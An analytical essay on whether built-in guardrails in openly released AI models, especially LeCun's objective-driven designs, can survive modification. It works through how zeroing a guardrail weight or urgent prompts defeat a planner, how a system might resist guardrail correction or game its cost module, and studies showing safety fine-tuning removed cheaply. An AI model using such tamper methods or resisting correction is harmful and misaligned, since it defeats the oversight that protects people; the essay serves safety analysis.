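# Open release of new AI architectures and the removability of built-in guardrails

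## The case for building safety in and releasing openly

A built-in guardrail is a safety feature that is part of an AI model or its design, unlike the protections a company applies on its own servers, such as watching for misuse or closing a customer's account. Open release means publishing a model or its design so that other people can run, study and change it. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, recommends both. He holds that engineers can make future AI safe through its design, and that AI platforms should be open to everyone. However, open release also leaves people free to change the guardrails.

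LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the family of methods behind most current AI. According to the Observer, he joined Facebook (now Meta) in 2013 to launch its AI research laboratory, later became the company's chief AI scientist, and left in late 2025 to start his own company, AMI Labs.

### The basic terms

A phone keyboard that suggests the next word is a small language model. Its *architecture* is the fixed series of calculations that uses the last few words to give every word in its dictionary a score. Its *weights* are the numbers in those calculations. They start out random, so the first suggestions are worthless. *Training* means running the keyboard over a large body of text and adjusting the weights slightly, many times over, until the words people actually wrote get high scores. *Fine-tuning* is a shorter round of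 training that starts from a finished model and uses a small set of new examples. A hospital might fine-tune the keyboard on its own notes so that it suggests drug names.

Suppose the maker also wants the keyboard never to suggest an obscenity. It can train the model to score such words low or add a rule to the program that removes them from the list, and in both cases the guardrail comes with the keyboard.

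A model has *open weights* if its developer posts the weights for anyone to download. It has a *published architecture* if the developer describes the design in a paper or in code, with or without trained weights. If the weights aren't available, anyone who wants to use the model has to train it. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) gives Meta's Llama and China's DeepSeek as examples of open-weight models, but notes that such models may not be fully open source, because the developer may keep the training data and code private. Some developers publish nearly everything. In November 2026 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi launched PAN 2, a model that shows in video what might follow from an action. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), the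 university released the weights and the code for training and running it.

### Safe by construction

Developers fine-tune large language models to refuse dangerous requests, but LeCun objects that someone can always jailbreak them by finding a prompt the developers did not foresee. In June 2026 he told a United Nations conference in New York that this makes language models "intrinsically unsafe", and he described an alternative he calls *objective-driven AI*. Such a system uses a world model to predict the results of actions and searches for actions that fulfil an objective. Its guardrails are further objectives that every plan must meet. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, he promised "safety guardrails that cannot be jailbroken", provided that the world model is accurate.

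By then he had been making the claim for more than two years. In early 2024, on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he gave as examples of such guardrails that a system should obey humans, but not if that would hurt other humans. The title of his lecture at Columbia University on 18 October 2024 promised systems that are "steerable and safe" (Currin, 2024, *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). On 8 July 2025 he told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that an objective-driven system could only pursue its objective within its guardrails, and would therefore be "safe by construction" (transcript in Digital Watch, 2025, *Steering the future of AI*). He used the phrase "by construction" again in a Newsweek interview, which VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quoted in March 2026.

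LeCun told Thompson that how to design or train the guardrails is "not a solved problem", though he thinks it is feasible. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said that there would be no mathematical proof of safety and that engineers would correct the guardrails as mistakes came to light, much as they spent decades making jet engines reliable. The confident "cannot" therefore describes a design that is still under development. It also covers only jailbreaks, in which a user types something into the system but does not modify the system itself.

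### Why LeCun wants the platform open

LeCun has advocated open release since at least 2023, when Meta released its language model Llama 2. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he told the VivaTech conference in June 2026 that Meta's leaders had argued every week over whether to release the model openly, until Mark Zuckerberg agreed. LeCun said that he and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had been vehemently in favour.

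LeCun's public reasoning has hardly changed since early 2024. He argues that people will soon get most of their information through AI assistants, and that no assistant can be free of bias because people disagree about what counts as bias. A democracy therefore needs many different assistants, for the same reason that it needs many newspapers. But training a large model from scratch is beyond the means of most countries, let alone most associations or small firms. He concludes that there must be open base models that others can adapt. He told Fridman that the concentration of power in proprietary AI was a much bigger danger than everything else, and he ended the Columbia lecture on the same point. He made the case again to Thompson in 2025 and at the United Nations on 23 June 2026 (date from Richardson, 2026, *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*).

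Fine-tuning is essential to this argument because a single open model that nobody could alter would be another shared source of information with one set of biases, which is the outcome LeCun wants to prevent. At the United Nations he said that once the open platform exists, "anybody can take this open platform and fine-tune it for their own purpose", and he named businesses, governments, academic groups and nonprofits. The Observer reported that a week earlier, at VivaTech, he had spoken of assistants that people would build for their own languages, value systems and political biases. He also told Fridman about a project in India to fine-tune Llama 2 for all 22 of the country's official languages, and about a former colleague who wanted to bring medical information to people in Senegal in the languages they speak.

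LeCun also argues that openness makes AI safer. When Thompson asked him for evidence of this in 2025, he pointed to the open-source software that runs the internet, where many people look for faults and fix them quickly. He added that researchers can hardly assess a model's safety unless they can run and modify it themselves. The point about research is a good one, but the comparison with internet software is weaker, because a repair to an open model protects only those who choose to install it, and somebody who wants the model to misbehave will not.

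On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun gave his most direct answer to how built-in safety and open release fit together. Fridman had imagined every government and political camp fine-tuning its own model. LeCun replied that there must be limits, as there are to free speech, and that in objective-driven systems "we can put guardrails in open source systems". These would be a minimum that everybody could accept, and communities would add their own fine-tuning and further guardrails. He described people only adding to what they receive, and did not explain in that answer what would keep the minimum in place if someone tried to remove it.

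A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its use, withdraw access and change what the model is allowed to do, but it loses this control if it releases the model openly. At a US Senate hearing on 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said of an uncontrolled release, "It's entirely out of your hands." LeCun takes this for self-interest. In a post of 22 November 2026, which NDTV reproduced, he accused Amodei of hyping the dangers so that open models would become illegal and Amodei would stay in control. Amodei had stated in July 2026 that Anthropic never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Whatever his motives, Amodei is right about the loss of control, and much depends on built-in guardrails because the developer can no longer rely on supervising the model's use after release.

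### Project Tapestry

LeCun can now pursue the shared open model through Project Tapestry. The AI Alliance (2026), a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations that promotes open-source AI, launched the project on 8 April 2026 and announced him as its chief science advisor. Participants in different countries are to train one base model together. Sensitive data stays with the institution that owns it, because each site trains on its own data and sends the others only the resulting weights, which they merge into the common model.

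The first result came on 1 September 2026. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) describes a trial in which four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models without moving any training data. The sites had to exchange weights often. When the engineers halved the number of merges but kept the total training the same, the result was about a third worse. The organisers plan a small base model of their own by the end of 2026 and a frontier model in summer 2027 at the earliest, if they can find the computing power, data and money.

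Each partner gains the right to make what the project calls a sovereign derivative, a version of the base model that the partner will "fully own and control". The AI Alliance says partners will be able to align these versions to their own laws, culture and values. In a statement the AI Alliance published in June 2026, LeCun said more broadly that no single company or country should determine who can build on AI, adapt it or benefit from it. Taken literally, this principle leaves nobody with the authority to forbid a particular adaptation.

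The organisers have given some thought to safety under these conditions. On the technical website, AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, one provisional work group is to define "safety-preservation constraints", and its remit also includes privacy and secure exchange of weights. Another group will turn the shared base into models that reflect each participant's values. The first group will have to settle how the constraints would bind a partner who fully controls its derivative.

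In the September trial, the engineers continued training a model on culturally specific material. Its answers to surveys about values changed, but its behaviour in open-ended use did not change significantly. This suggests that altering a model's values can be harder than it sounds, and that some changes a partner wants may not be easy to make. The result concerns cultural outlook, however, and does not show that refusals of dangerous requests are equally hard to change.

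For now, Tapestry works on language models, whose safeguards LeCun considers weak. AMI Labs works on the objective-driven systems that he hopes will be safe.

### AMI Labs and other advocates

AMI Labs, short for Advanced Machine Intelligence, is a Paris company with LeCun as executive chairman. In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion, to develop world models for uses such as industrial control, robotics and health care. LeCun has long championed open research, and he left Meta partly because of talk of restricting publications there, according to French Tech Journal. But at a conference panel in September 2026, AMI's co-founder Michael Rabbat said that the company was still doing research and would talk about its work when it was ready. He later added by email that it had no plans for public announcements about products or dates, according to Cadena 3's *Las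 empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*.

On 29 October, LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted a study online claiming that a small, well-trained model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size (Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*). The study leaves open whether AMI Labs will release the weights of an objective-driven system, publish only the design, or do neither. That choice matters because it determines what other people would have access to.

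LeCun is the clearest example of someone committed to both built-in safety and open release. The AI Alliance shares his commitment to openness and has put preserving safety on Tapestry's agenda, but it has not endorsed guardrail objectives specifically. Eric Xing, the president of the Abu Dhabi university, oversaw the open release of PAN 2 and so shares LeCun's interest in open world models. But that launch focused on simulation and what others might build, so it gives little reason to think he believes in built-in guardrails.

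### The argument against relying on built-in guardrails

The objection to combining the two commitments has five premises:

1. The guardrail is part of what the developer releases.
2. Whoever holds the release can change or omit any part of it.
3. Doing so is cheap and leaves the system's abilities intact.
4. Some people will do it.
5. The results can do serious harm that intact systems will not prevent.

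If all five hold, a built-in guardrail does not make an openly released system safe in other hands.

A guardrail could still protect the many people who use a system as they received it, including from the system's own mistakes. It also doesn't follow that developers should keep their models closed. LeCun could accept every premise and still judge that control of the world's information by a few companies would be worse, but he could not then offer the guardrail as the reason open release is safe.

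A built-in guardrail is almost by definition part of the release, since a safety feature that stays on the developer's servers is not built in. Holders can change the guardrail because they have the files, or the published design, on a machine that the developer does not control. A developer might try to limit that power with some kind of lock, but it is then debatable whether the model is still open in LeCun's sense.

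Being able to remove a system's guardrails in principle matters little if doing so takes as much money and skill as building a new system, or ruins the abilities that made the system worth having. Whether it does is an empirical question. There is evidence for language models, but much less for objective-driven systems, so judgments about those have to rely on the published designs.

If enough people have a model, some will remove its guardrail, even if very few are inclined to. LeCun told Fridman in early 2024 that Llama 2 already had millions of downloads. Suppose, for illustration, that one million people have a model and each independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of removing its guardrail. The probability that nobody removes it is (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, or about 0.00005. One person is enough, because others can copy the modified file.

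LeCun's real disagreement is with the last premise. He told the United Nations that people greatly overestimate the danger from language models, because the models repeat what is already in textbooks, building a weapon takes much more than a recipe, and defenders can use the same systems to find and repair their own weaknesses. He acknowledged that his friend Bengio is much more worried about misuse. But even if LeCun is right about language models, most of this defence depends on their limited intelligence. In the same session he said that objective-driven systems, the ones he wants guardrails for, might one day reach human-level intelligence, perhaps decades from now. He cannot count on limited intelligence to keep a modified copy of such a system harmless, so he would have to rely on his other answer, that the well-behaved systems will keep the bad ones in check.

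## What a guardrail objective is and whom it binds

In objective-driven AI, a guardrail objective is one of the costs a system adds up when it compares the predicted results of possible actions. LeCun (2022) described the design at length in the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* and expected that resolving the obstacles would probably take many years.

### From perception to action

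In LeCun's design, a robot carrying a box across a warehouse where people are working first uses a *perception* module to turn camera images into a compact description of the current state, such as the positions of the robot, shelves and people. An *actor* proposes a series of movements. The *world model* predicts the states that would follow, and a *cost module* gives each predicted state a number, which LeCun likens to discomfort. The actor revises the movements to lower the total, and the world model predicts again. Once the actor has found a plan with a low total, the robot carries out the first movement or two, observes the new state and plans again.

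Control engineers have long used this procedure under the name model-predictive control. LeCun says his system differs because it would learn its world model and its cost function. But one part of the cost module, which he calls the *intrinsic cost*, stays fixed, and safety guardrails belong there. For a robot, the intrinsic cost might include terms for excessive force, dangerous heat or a low battery, along with social drives such as finding human pain unpleasant. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a summary published four months before the paper, also lists the "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints".

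The *trainable critic*, the part that learns, estimates future intrinsic cost. For a past state in the system's memory, it compares its estimate with the intrinsic cost that the system recorded some time later, and adjusts the estimate to reduce the difference. If the intrinsic cost has a term for collisions, the critic can learn to assign a high cost to driving fast towards a blind corner, because collisions tend to follow.

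Another module, the *configurator*, adjusts all the others to the task at hand. LeCun admits that it is the most mysterious part of his proposal and that he does not know how it would learn to break a complex task into steps.

Planning of this kind is slow, so LeCun adds a reactive mode in which the system goes straight from the perceived state to an action, without using the world model or the cost module. The system acquires these reactions by training a separate network to imitate plans it made through the slower process. A guardrail therefore influences a reaction only through the plans the network learned to imitate. It does not check the reaction itself, so if the imitation is poor in an unusual situation, the guardrail will not catch the mistake.

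### The planning rule and a worked example

LeCun later showed the guardrails separately in his diagrams. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), his slides for a lecture at MIT, separates a task objective, which measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, from guardrail objectives, defined as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The guardrail objectives apply to every predicted state along the way, so the robot cannot make up for running into someone by reaching the right shelf.

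In the 2022 paper, each term of the intrinsic cost has a weight that determines how much it counts. Putting the weights together with the later diagrams gives this rule: of all the plans considered, choose the one with the lowest

total cost = task cost + w₁ × G₁ + w₂ × G₂ + …

G₁ is the first guardrail's cost, summed over all the states the world model predicts for the plan, and w₁ is that guardrail's weight. G₂ and w₂ are the same quantities for the second guardrail, and so on.

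Suppose the robot has two plans and one guardrail, which penalizes passing too close to a person. Plan A goes straight down an aisle where somebody is stacking shelves. It is quick, so its task cost is 2, but it has a guardrail violation of 1. Plan B detours through another aisle, with a task cost of 5 and no violation.

| Weight of the guardrail | Total for plan A | Total for plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
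| 10 | 2 + 10 × 1 = 12 | 5 + 10 × 0 = 5 | B |
| 0 | 2 + 0 × 1 = 2 | 5 + 0 × 0 = 5 | A |

Changing one number, the weight, from 10 to 0 reverses the choice. The rest of the system is unchanged, so the robot still detects the person, still predicts that plan A will bring it too close, and is as good at finding routes as before. Any weight below 3 would also make it choose plan A. The guardrail could still be in the file, exactly as its designers wrote it, and have no effect on what the robot does.

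In this simple planner, removing a guardrail takes almost no effort and leaves the system's abilities intact. In the complete 2022 design, some caution would probably remain after the change, because the critic has learned to predict the old guardrail costs and the system's quick reactions imitate plans made under the old weights. But the critic keeps learning from whatever intrinsic costs the system records, and new plans can retrain the reactions, so the remaining caution might well fade in ordinary use. Nobody can say how long that would take without testing a complete system.

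### Penalties and prohibitions

The rule above lets the system violate the guardrail when avoiding the violation would raise the task cost enough. If the other aisle is blocked and the detour has a task cost of 13, plan B's total is higher than plan A's 12, and the robot drives past the person even though the guardrail has its full weight. A larger weight makes this rarer, but a high enough task cost can exceed any finite weight.

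With a hard constraint, the system instead discards every plan with a violation above zero, then picks the remaining plan with the lowest task cost. It rejects Plan A, however long the detour. If no plan remains, the robot has to stop or do something else its designers declared safe in advance.

LeCun describes guardrails as constraints, but his published equations treat them as penalties. In the MIT slides, he proposed a dialogue system that plans the content of an answer before a language model puts it into words, with guardrail costs for matters such as factuality and toxicity. He wrote that these modules "implement constraints" and that minimising the costs "gives guarantees". But minimisation at best finds the plan with the lowest total cost, and that plan may include a violation if the alternatives have higher totals.

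This matters for LeCun's claim that users could not jailbreak such a system. Suppose a user cannot change the guardrail but can tell the robot that the delivery is urgent, which multiplies all task costs by five. Plan A now costs 10 + 10 = 20 and plan B costs 25, so the robot takes plan A. The designers could prevent this by capping task costs or by using a hard constraint. LeCun's claim is plausible for a system with either feature, but it does not follow from cost minimisation alone.

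Both methods also depend on the world model. If it fails to predict that the person will step back into the aisle, plan A has a predicted violation of zero and passes both tests. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides for a lecture at Harvard on 28 March 2024, lists planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve.

Someone who holds the file can get around a hard constraint as easily as a penalty. The limit on permitted violations is also a number, and raising it from 0 to 1 allows plan A again.

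### Three senses of "immutable"

LeCun writes that the intrinsic cost must be "immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)". "Immutable" can mean that the system's learning does not alter the guardrail, that the running system's actions cannot alter it, or that a person who has the model file cannot alter it. A designer could achieve any one of these without the others.

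**Fixed against learning.** Engineers choose which numbers in a network training can change, so they can exclude the guardrail from training. This is the sense of "fixed" that LeCun explains most clearly. He contrasts the immutable intrinsic cost with the trainable critic, and makes the cost immutable because the system might otherwise drift towards bad behaviour.

The configurator can still change the weights of the intrinsic cost, even though the functions themselves stay the same. As the worked example shows, controlling a guardrail's weight amounts to controlling the guardrail. LeCun warned that complex modulation of the intrinsic cost could make the system's basic drives hard to control, including the terms that implement safety guardrails, and he suggested allowing only simple changes of weight. A more cautious designer would not let the configurator change the guardrail weights at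 all.

Keeping a guardrail fixed during learning has an advantage for open release. A hospital that adapts the robot to its own corridors can retrain the world model without changing the guardrail's code. It would not lose the guardrail by accident, as might happen with a language model, where the same weights hold both the abilities and the refusals.

A capable system with access to computers might find a way to edit its own cost module and switch off the guardrail. The planning rule gives some protection because the system evaluates every plan with its current guardrail. Suppose it considers switching the guardrail off and then taking plan A. The robot would still pass too close to a person in the predicted future, so the current guardrail would still add 10, bringing the total cost to at least 12. Switching off the guardrail therefore gains the system nothing. This protection fails if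 the world model does not predict the violation or the guardrail does not detect it. Ordinary computer security can add protection by denying the program permission to write to its own files.

The costs in the planning rule apply only to the system's plans. An engineer who opens the file on her own computer can change the weight without the system planning anything. Stopping her would require something outside the planning rule, such as a technical lock on the file.

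LeCun's words "nor to external modifications" can cover this case, but they only state a requirement, in brackets. He gives no method for meeting it, either there or in his description of the cost module, and he does not include the problem in his list of what the proposed model still lacks. He explains "hard-wired" as "immutable, non trainable", which again concerns learning, not a physical circuit. In software, training does not change a hard-wired function, but a programmer can edit it like any other code.

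In the Harvard slides, under the heading of policy, LeCun added to his plan for open, adaptable models that "guardrail objectives will be shared for safety". Sharing the guardrails would let outsiders inspect them for mistakes. It would also give them to every group that adapts a model, and LeCun does not explain in the slides what would keep a group from changing them.

The modular design may even make a guardrail easier to remove, since its designers put it in a separate, labelled place. This separation also helps safety research. In an online discussion of LeCun's paper, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out that researchers working on such a design know where the world model and the critic are in memory and what each one does, even if they cannot interpret the numbers inside. Another participant doubted that the labels would be reliable, because values and planning can leak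 from one module into another during training. If that is right, changing the guardrail's weight would leave more of the old behaviour in place than the worked example suggests. Leakage is not a problem for someone who has only the published design, because they can build a planner without the guardrail from the start, as some developers already have.

### What to write in the module

Byrnes started that discussion by arguing, in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023), that nobody yet knows what code to put into the intrinsic cost to make a highly capable system controllable or make it care about people. This objection applies even if nobody removes the guardrails. LeCun's paper gives only a few phrases on the subject, such as taking pleasure in nearby humans' joy.

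Byrnes first looks at hunger, pain and curiosity, drives unrelated to kindness that LeCun mentions as possible parts of the intrinsic cost. A system that minimises hunger, meaning a low battery, does better if it can recharge without asking anyone, so it has a reason to gain control over its situation. The same goes for avoiding pain or satisfying curiosity. Byrnes argues that leaving out these three drives would not be enough, because curiosity may be essential for learning and because almost any ambitious goal creates similar reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

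He then tries to construct the kindness LeCun has in mind. People watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame on whether the humans nearby are happy, whether they are praising the robot and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers train a network to predict the ratings, freeze its weights and install it as part of the intrinsic cost. Byrnes thinks this could fail if the frozen network gives wrong scores in situations unlike any the raters saw, or if the critic wrongly estimates the future cost of plans unlike any the system has tried.

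Searching for low-cost plans makes both failures more likely, because the search favours plans whose cost the system underestimates. One of Byrnes's examples is a system that keeps people in bed on a heroin drip while they thank it. In another, a system discovers that films of happy people also get good scores, starts making its own, and finds that certain visual textures raise the score further. The second system gets round its guardrail without altering it, so preventing the running system from changing the module would not have helped.

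The replies did not settle the matter. One commenter thought the module would receive the world model's internal description of the situation instead of raw video. Byrnes agreed this might reduce the first problem, but said people would then have to label descriptions they could hardly understand. He also asked how an immutable module could work with descriptions that change as the world model learns. For example, if the number that used to represent the distance to the nearest person comes to represent something else, a guardrail that still treats it as a distance will give meaningless scores.

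That question is especially difficult for open release, because fine-tuning a world model can change its internal descriptions. The hospital in the earlier example might accidentally disable the guardrail without changing its code. The designers could fix the format of the guardrail's input, or test the guardrail again after every adaptation, but then the safety of an adapted copy depends on work by whoever adapts it.

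Another commenter suggested separate networks that would translate the world model's descriptions into readable text, but did not know how to train them alongside the critic. Peter McCluskey proposed training a network on large amounts of video and text to predict what a typical human would feel. Byrnes replied that this was a sensible start but did not address the hard part. He guessed that the human brain's innate drives would come to hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of simplified code, and that nobody knows what those lines are.

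Byrnes's objection is persuasive against broad guardrails, such as one against harming people by any means, but weaker against narrow ones. Engineers can already write a term that penalises a robot for pressing too hard or moving fast near a person, and such terms could prevent many accidents. But a system that could help someone plan a crime would need a guardrail that detects harm in forms its designers did not list, and LeCun has not shown how to write one. He acknowledges part of this gap by listing "learning cost modules" among the unsolved problems in both sets of slides.

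Byrnes argues that vagueness about the guardrail is a special problem, even though a vision paper leaves every component vague, because the order of discovery matters. Researchers might find out how to build a powerful planner, and perhaps publish the method openly, before anyone knows how to make it care about people. He would halt the rest of the research programme until that problem is solved. One can accept his point about order without going that far. A system with a vague world model does not work yet, but one with a good world model and a vague guardrail works and may be dangerous, and nobody can take back its design once it is published.

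### Correcting a guardrail that is wrong

If nobody knows exactly what to write, the first versions will contain mistakes, as LeCun expects. In the Harvard slides, he wrote that the way to align AI with human purposes is trial and error, with tests in closed environments, and he compared designing objectives to making laws. Legislatures amend laws that turn out badly. A guardrail can be amended only if its holders can change it, in which case they can also remove it.

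A seemingly reasonable guardrail that counts any physical contact with a person as a violation would stop a robot from helping up a worker who has collapsed in the aisle. If the guardrail is fixed in all three senses, every copy of the robot will keep making the same mistake. The running system might also resist correction, for the same reason that it would not switch off its own guardrail. It evaluates the future with its present cost functions, and a future in which engineers have permitted contact contains more of what it now counts as violations.

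Under LeCun's suggestion on the Lex Fridman Podcast that communities add their own guardrails to a common minimum, people could add guardrails but never remove any. Whether this works depends on whether the guardrails are penalties or hard constraints. With penalties, a community could correct the mistake of leaving an injured person on the floor by adding a cost for it that outweighs the cost of contact. But an added cost can just as easily defeat a good guardrail. In the first example, adding a cost of 8 for the longer route raises plan B's total to 13, so the robot chooses plan A at 12. With hard constraints, additions can only rule out more plans, so they cannot weaken the common minimum, but they also cannot allow the robot to help the worker up.

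A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed treating immutability as a matter of degree. The intrinsic cost would change "very slowly, with governance and caution", and only between versions of a system. The world model would have to change slowly too, so that the guardrail and people's understanding of the system could keep up. The commenter thought that even a new version every six months might be too fast, and suggested intervals of about five years.

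This is a sensible answer for a developer who runs the system on its own servers and can replace the old version everywhere at once. After an open release, the correction reaches only the holders who choose to install it. Reaching the rest would require someone to have exclusive power to change the guardrail in every copy, which would conflict with the full control that Project Tapestry promises its partners.

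## How safety training has been removed from released language models

The third premise of the argument is that removing a built-in guardrail is cheap and leaves the system's abilities intact. Nobody has built a complete objective-driven system to test this on, but researchers can test it on language models. Companies have released many of these models with safety training, and since 2023 researchers have been undoing that training to see what removal costs and how much of the model's ability survives.

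### What safety training changes

A developer first trains a language model on a vast amount of text. This stage, called *pre-training*, supplies nearly all of the model's abilities, from French grammar to organic chemistry. The developer then fine-tunes the model to follow instructions but refuse harmful ones. The developer may train it on dangerous requests paired with refusals, or reward it for answers that people rate as safer.

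Safety training mostly changes which requests a model will help with and has little effect on its knowledge. A safety-trained model may refuse to help someone poison a neighbour but still explain the same toxin to a pharmacology student. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to measure a model's knowledge separately from how readily it helps. It tests knowledge with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, which models rarely refuse to answer because the questions are harmless in themselves. The paper also cites research that found refusal depends on a small, separable part of the network's computation.

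Experiments have shown that people can remove a language model's refusals without damaging its abilities, even though the same weights hold both. This would probably be possible if refusal is separable from those abilities.

### The first experiments

In October 2023, two groups published attempts to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, the conversational version of Llama 2, whose open release LeCun had argued for at Meta.

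Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned each of two models on 10, 50 or 100 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The models were the smallest Llama 2-Chat, which has 7 billion weights, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its servers. They then gave each one 330 new requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibited. GPT-4, a stronger model, graded every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers graded 5, the most harmful.

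| Harmful examples used | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2-Chat (7 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Qi and colleagues removed the safety training from language models by fine-tuning them on a few examples. Using ten examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service. The developers had used thousands or even millions of examples for safety training, and Qi and colleagues concluded that this training makes only "relatively surface-level changes". The modified models also complied with kinds of request not in the examples, so they had evidently learned to comply more generally.

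Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned the largest Llama 2-Chat model to remove its safety training. The model has 70 billion weights and was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. They used a single graphics processor and spent less than $200. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), while the modified one refused 5 (0.6%).

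These researchers also checked whether the model had become worse at other tasks. Its score rose from 0.62 to 0.63 on a broad test of academic knowledge and from 0.82 to 0.83 on a test of common-sense reasoning. The gains are too small to count as an improvement, but the model clearly did not get worse.

Lermen and colleagues compared this with jailbreaking, the weakness that LeCun emphasises. When given a simple jailbreak, the original Llama 2-Chat models still refused 35 to 55% of harmful requests, while the modified 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions refused none. Someone who has the weights therefore has a more reliable way past the guardrail than someone who can only prompt the model.

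$200 is very little compared with the cost of developing a new model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Llama 2 may have cost much less, but even for a model that cost $1 million, $200 would be one 5,000th of the cost.

### TamperBench

The 2023 experiments covered a handful of models, and developers might have made safety training harder to remove since then. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, therefore ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Of the nine kinds of modification they applied, two imitate a well-meaning user who fine-tunes the model on harmless data, and seven are deliberate attacks. For each model and modification, they tried 40 settings and kept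 the most harmful result.

StrongREJECT, an automatic grader, scored the harm in each answer to a dangerous request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. A set of 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, measured how much ability the model retained. A result counted only if the model's MMLU-Pro score had fallen by no more than a tenth.

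That condition matters because a careless modification can ruin a model. When the researchers dropped it and selected only for the highest harm score, one Qwen model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model complies with any request but is of little help to a criminal. The condition is also a reasonable guide to other abilities, since models that lost a tenth or more on MMLU-Pro usually lost as much on tests of mathematics, programming, conversation and following instructions.

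For each of the 21 models, at least one modification produced a harm score above 0.74 while meeting the condition. Among ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the highest scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. The average over all deliberate attacks was almost as high, at 0.82 to 0.85, so an attacker would not need to know which method works best.

One of the Mistral models already scored 0.64 before anyone modified it, so its high score afterwards partly reflects weak safety training. The grader also gives higher scores to convincing answers, even though they can be wrong.

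Five of the 21 models were versions of a Llama model that other researchers had trained to withstand tampering. This training generally did not help against deliberate attacks. One method lowered the worst harm score by 0.12, but that version scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary model. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven such training methods to three models themselves, and none of the methods made a model resistant to the full range of attacks while keeping it useful.

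Models with 8 billion weights are small by current standards, but larger ones were no harder to modify in a preliminary trial with fewer methods. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights reached 0.88 and a Llama model with 70 billion reached 0.93, about as high as smaller models from the same families or higher. These are only two models, but the results agree with what Lermen and colleagues found in 2023. The tests cover only models that have learned to refuse. They do not cover models whose developers left dangerous material out of the training data so that there is less to extract.

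### Ten minutes without special hardware

Specialists carried out all of these experiments, but in May 2026 Financial Times journalists removed the guardrails of Meta's Llama 3.3 using free software that someone else had written for the purpose. It took them less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' reprint of the report. The modified model then answered questions about a poison that the original refused to discuss. The software's developer told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards of a newer Google model, Gemma 4, within 90 minutes of its release.

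The report gives no measure of how well the modified Llama performed on ordinary tasks, so it is better evidence of how easily safety features can be removed than of which abilities the model kept. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that removing them used to take a more informed and persistent person and is now much easier for the average person. Google did not dispute the result. It called this kind of removal a known technical challenge for all open models and said that it evaluates its models thoroughly before release.

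The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had reached a similar judgement in February. Both closed and open models can refuse harmful requests, but the safeguards of open models are "much easier to remove". The report predicted that many users would lack the skill or the incentive to remove them, and its main concern was highly motivated people. The newspaper's test weakens the point about skill, since a journalist can now do it in ten minutes, but most people still lack the incentive because they have no wish to ask an assistant about poisons.

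Experts who favour open models do not seem to dispute that safety training can be removed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that open-weight models decentralise power and make safety research possible, but also that people can tamper with them in any way they choose. The third premise therefore looks secure for refusals in language models. Removing them was already cheap in 2023, did little or no damage to the model's other abilities, and now takes less skill than it did then.

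### Losing safety by accident

In the cases so far, the person modifying the model wanted to remove its refusals. Qi and colleagues found that people can also remove them by accident. They fine-tuned both of their models on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used datasets of ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and repeated the test with 330 harmful requests.

After one pass of training on the Alpaca dataset, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2-Chat. Training on the Dolly dataset raised it to 23.9% and 12.1%, respectively. The researchers suggest that a model may lose its safety training as it learns something new, or that training it to be as helpful as possible may weaken its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

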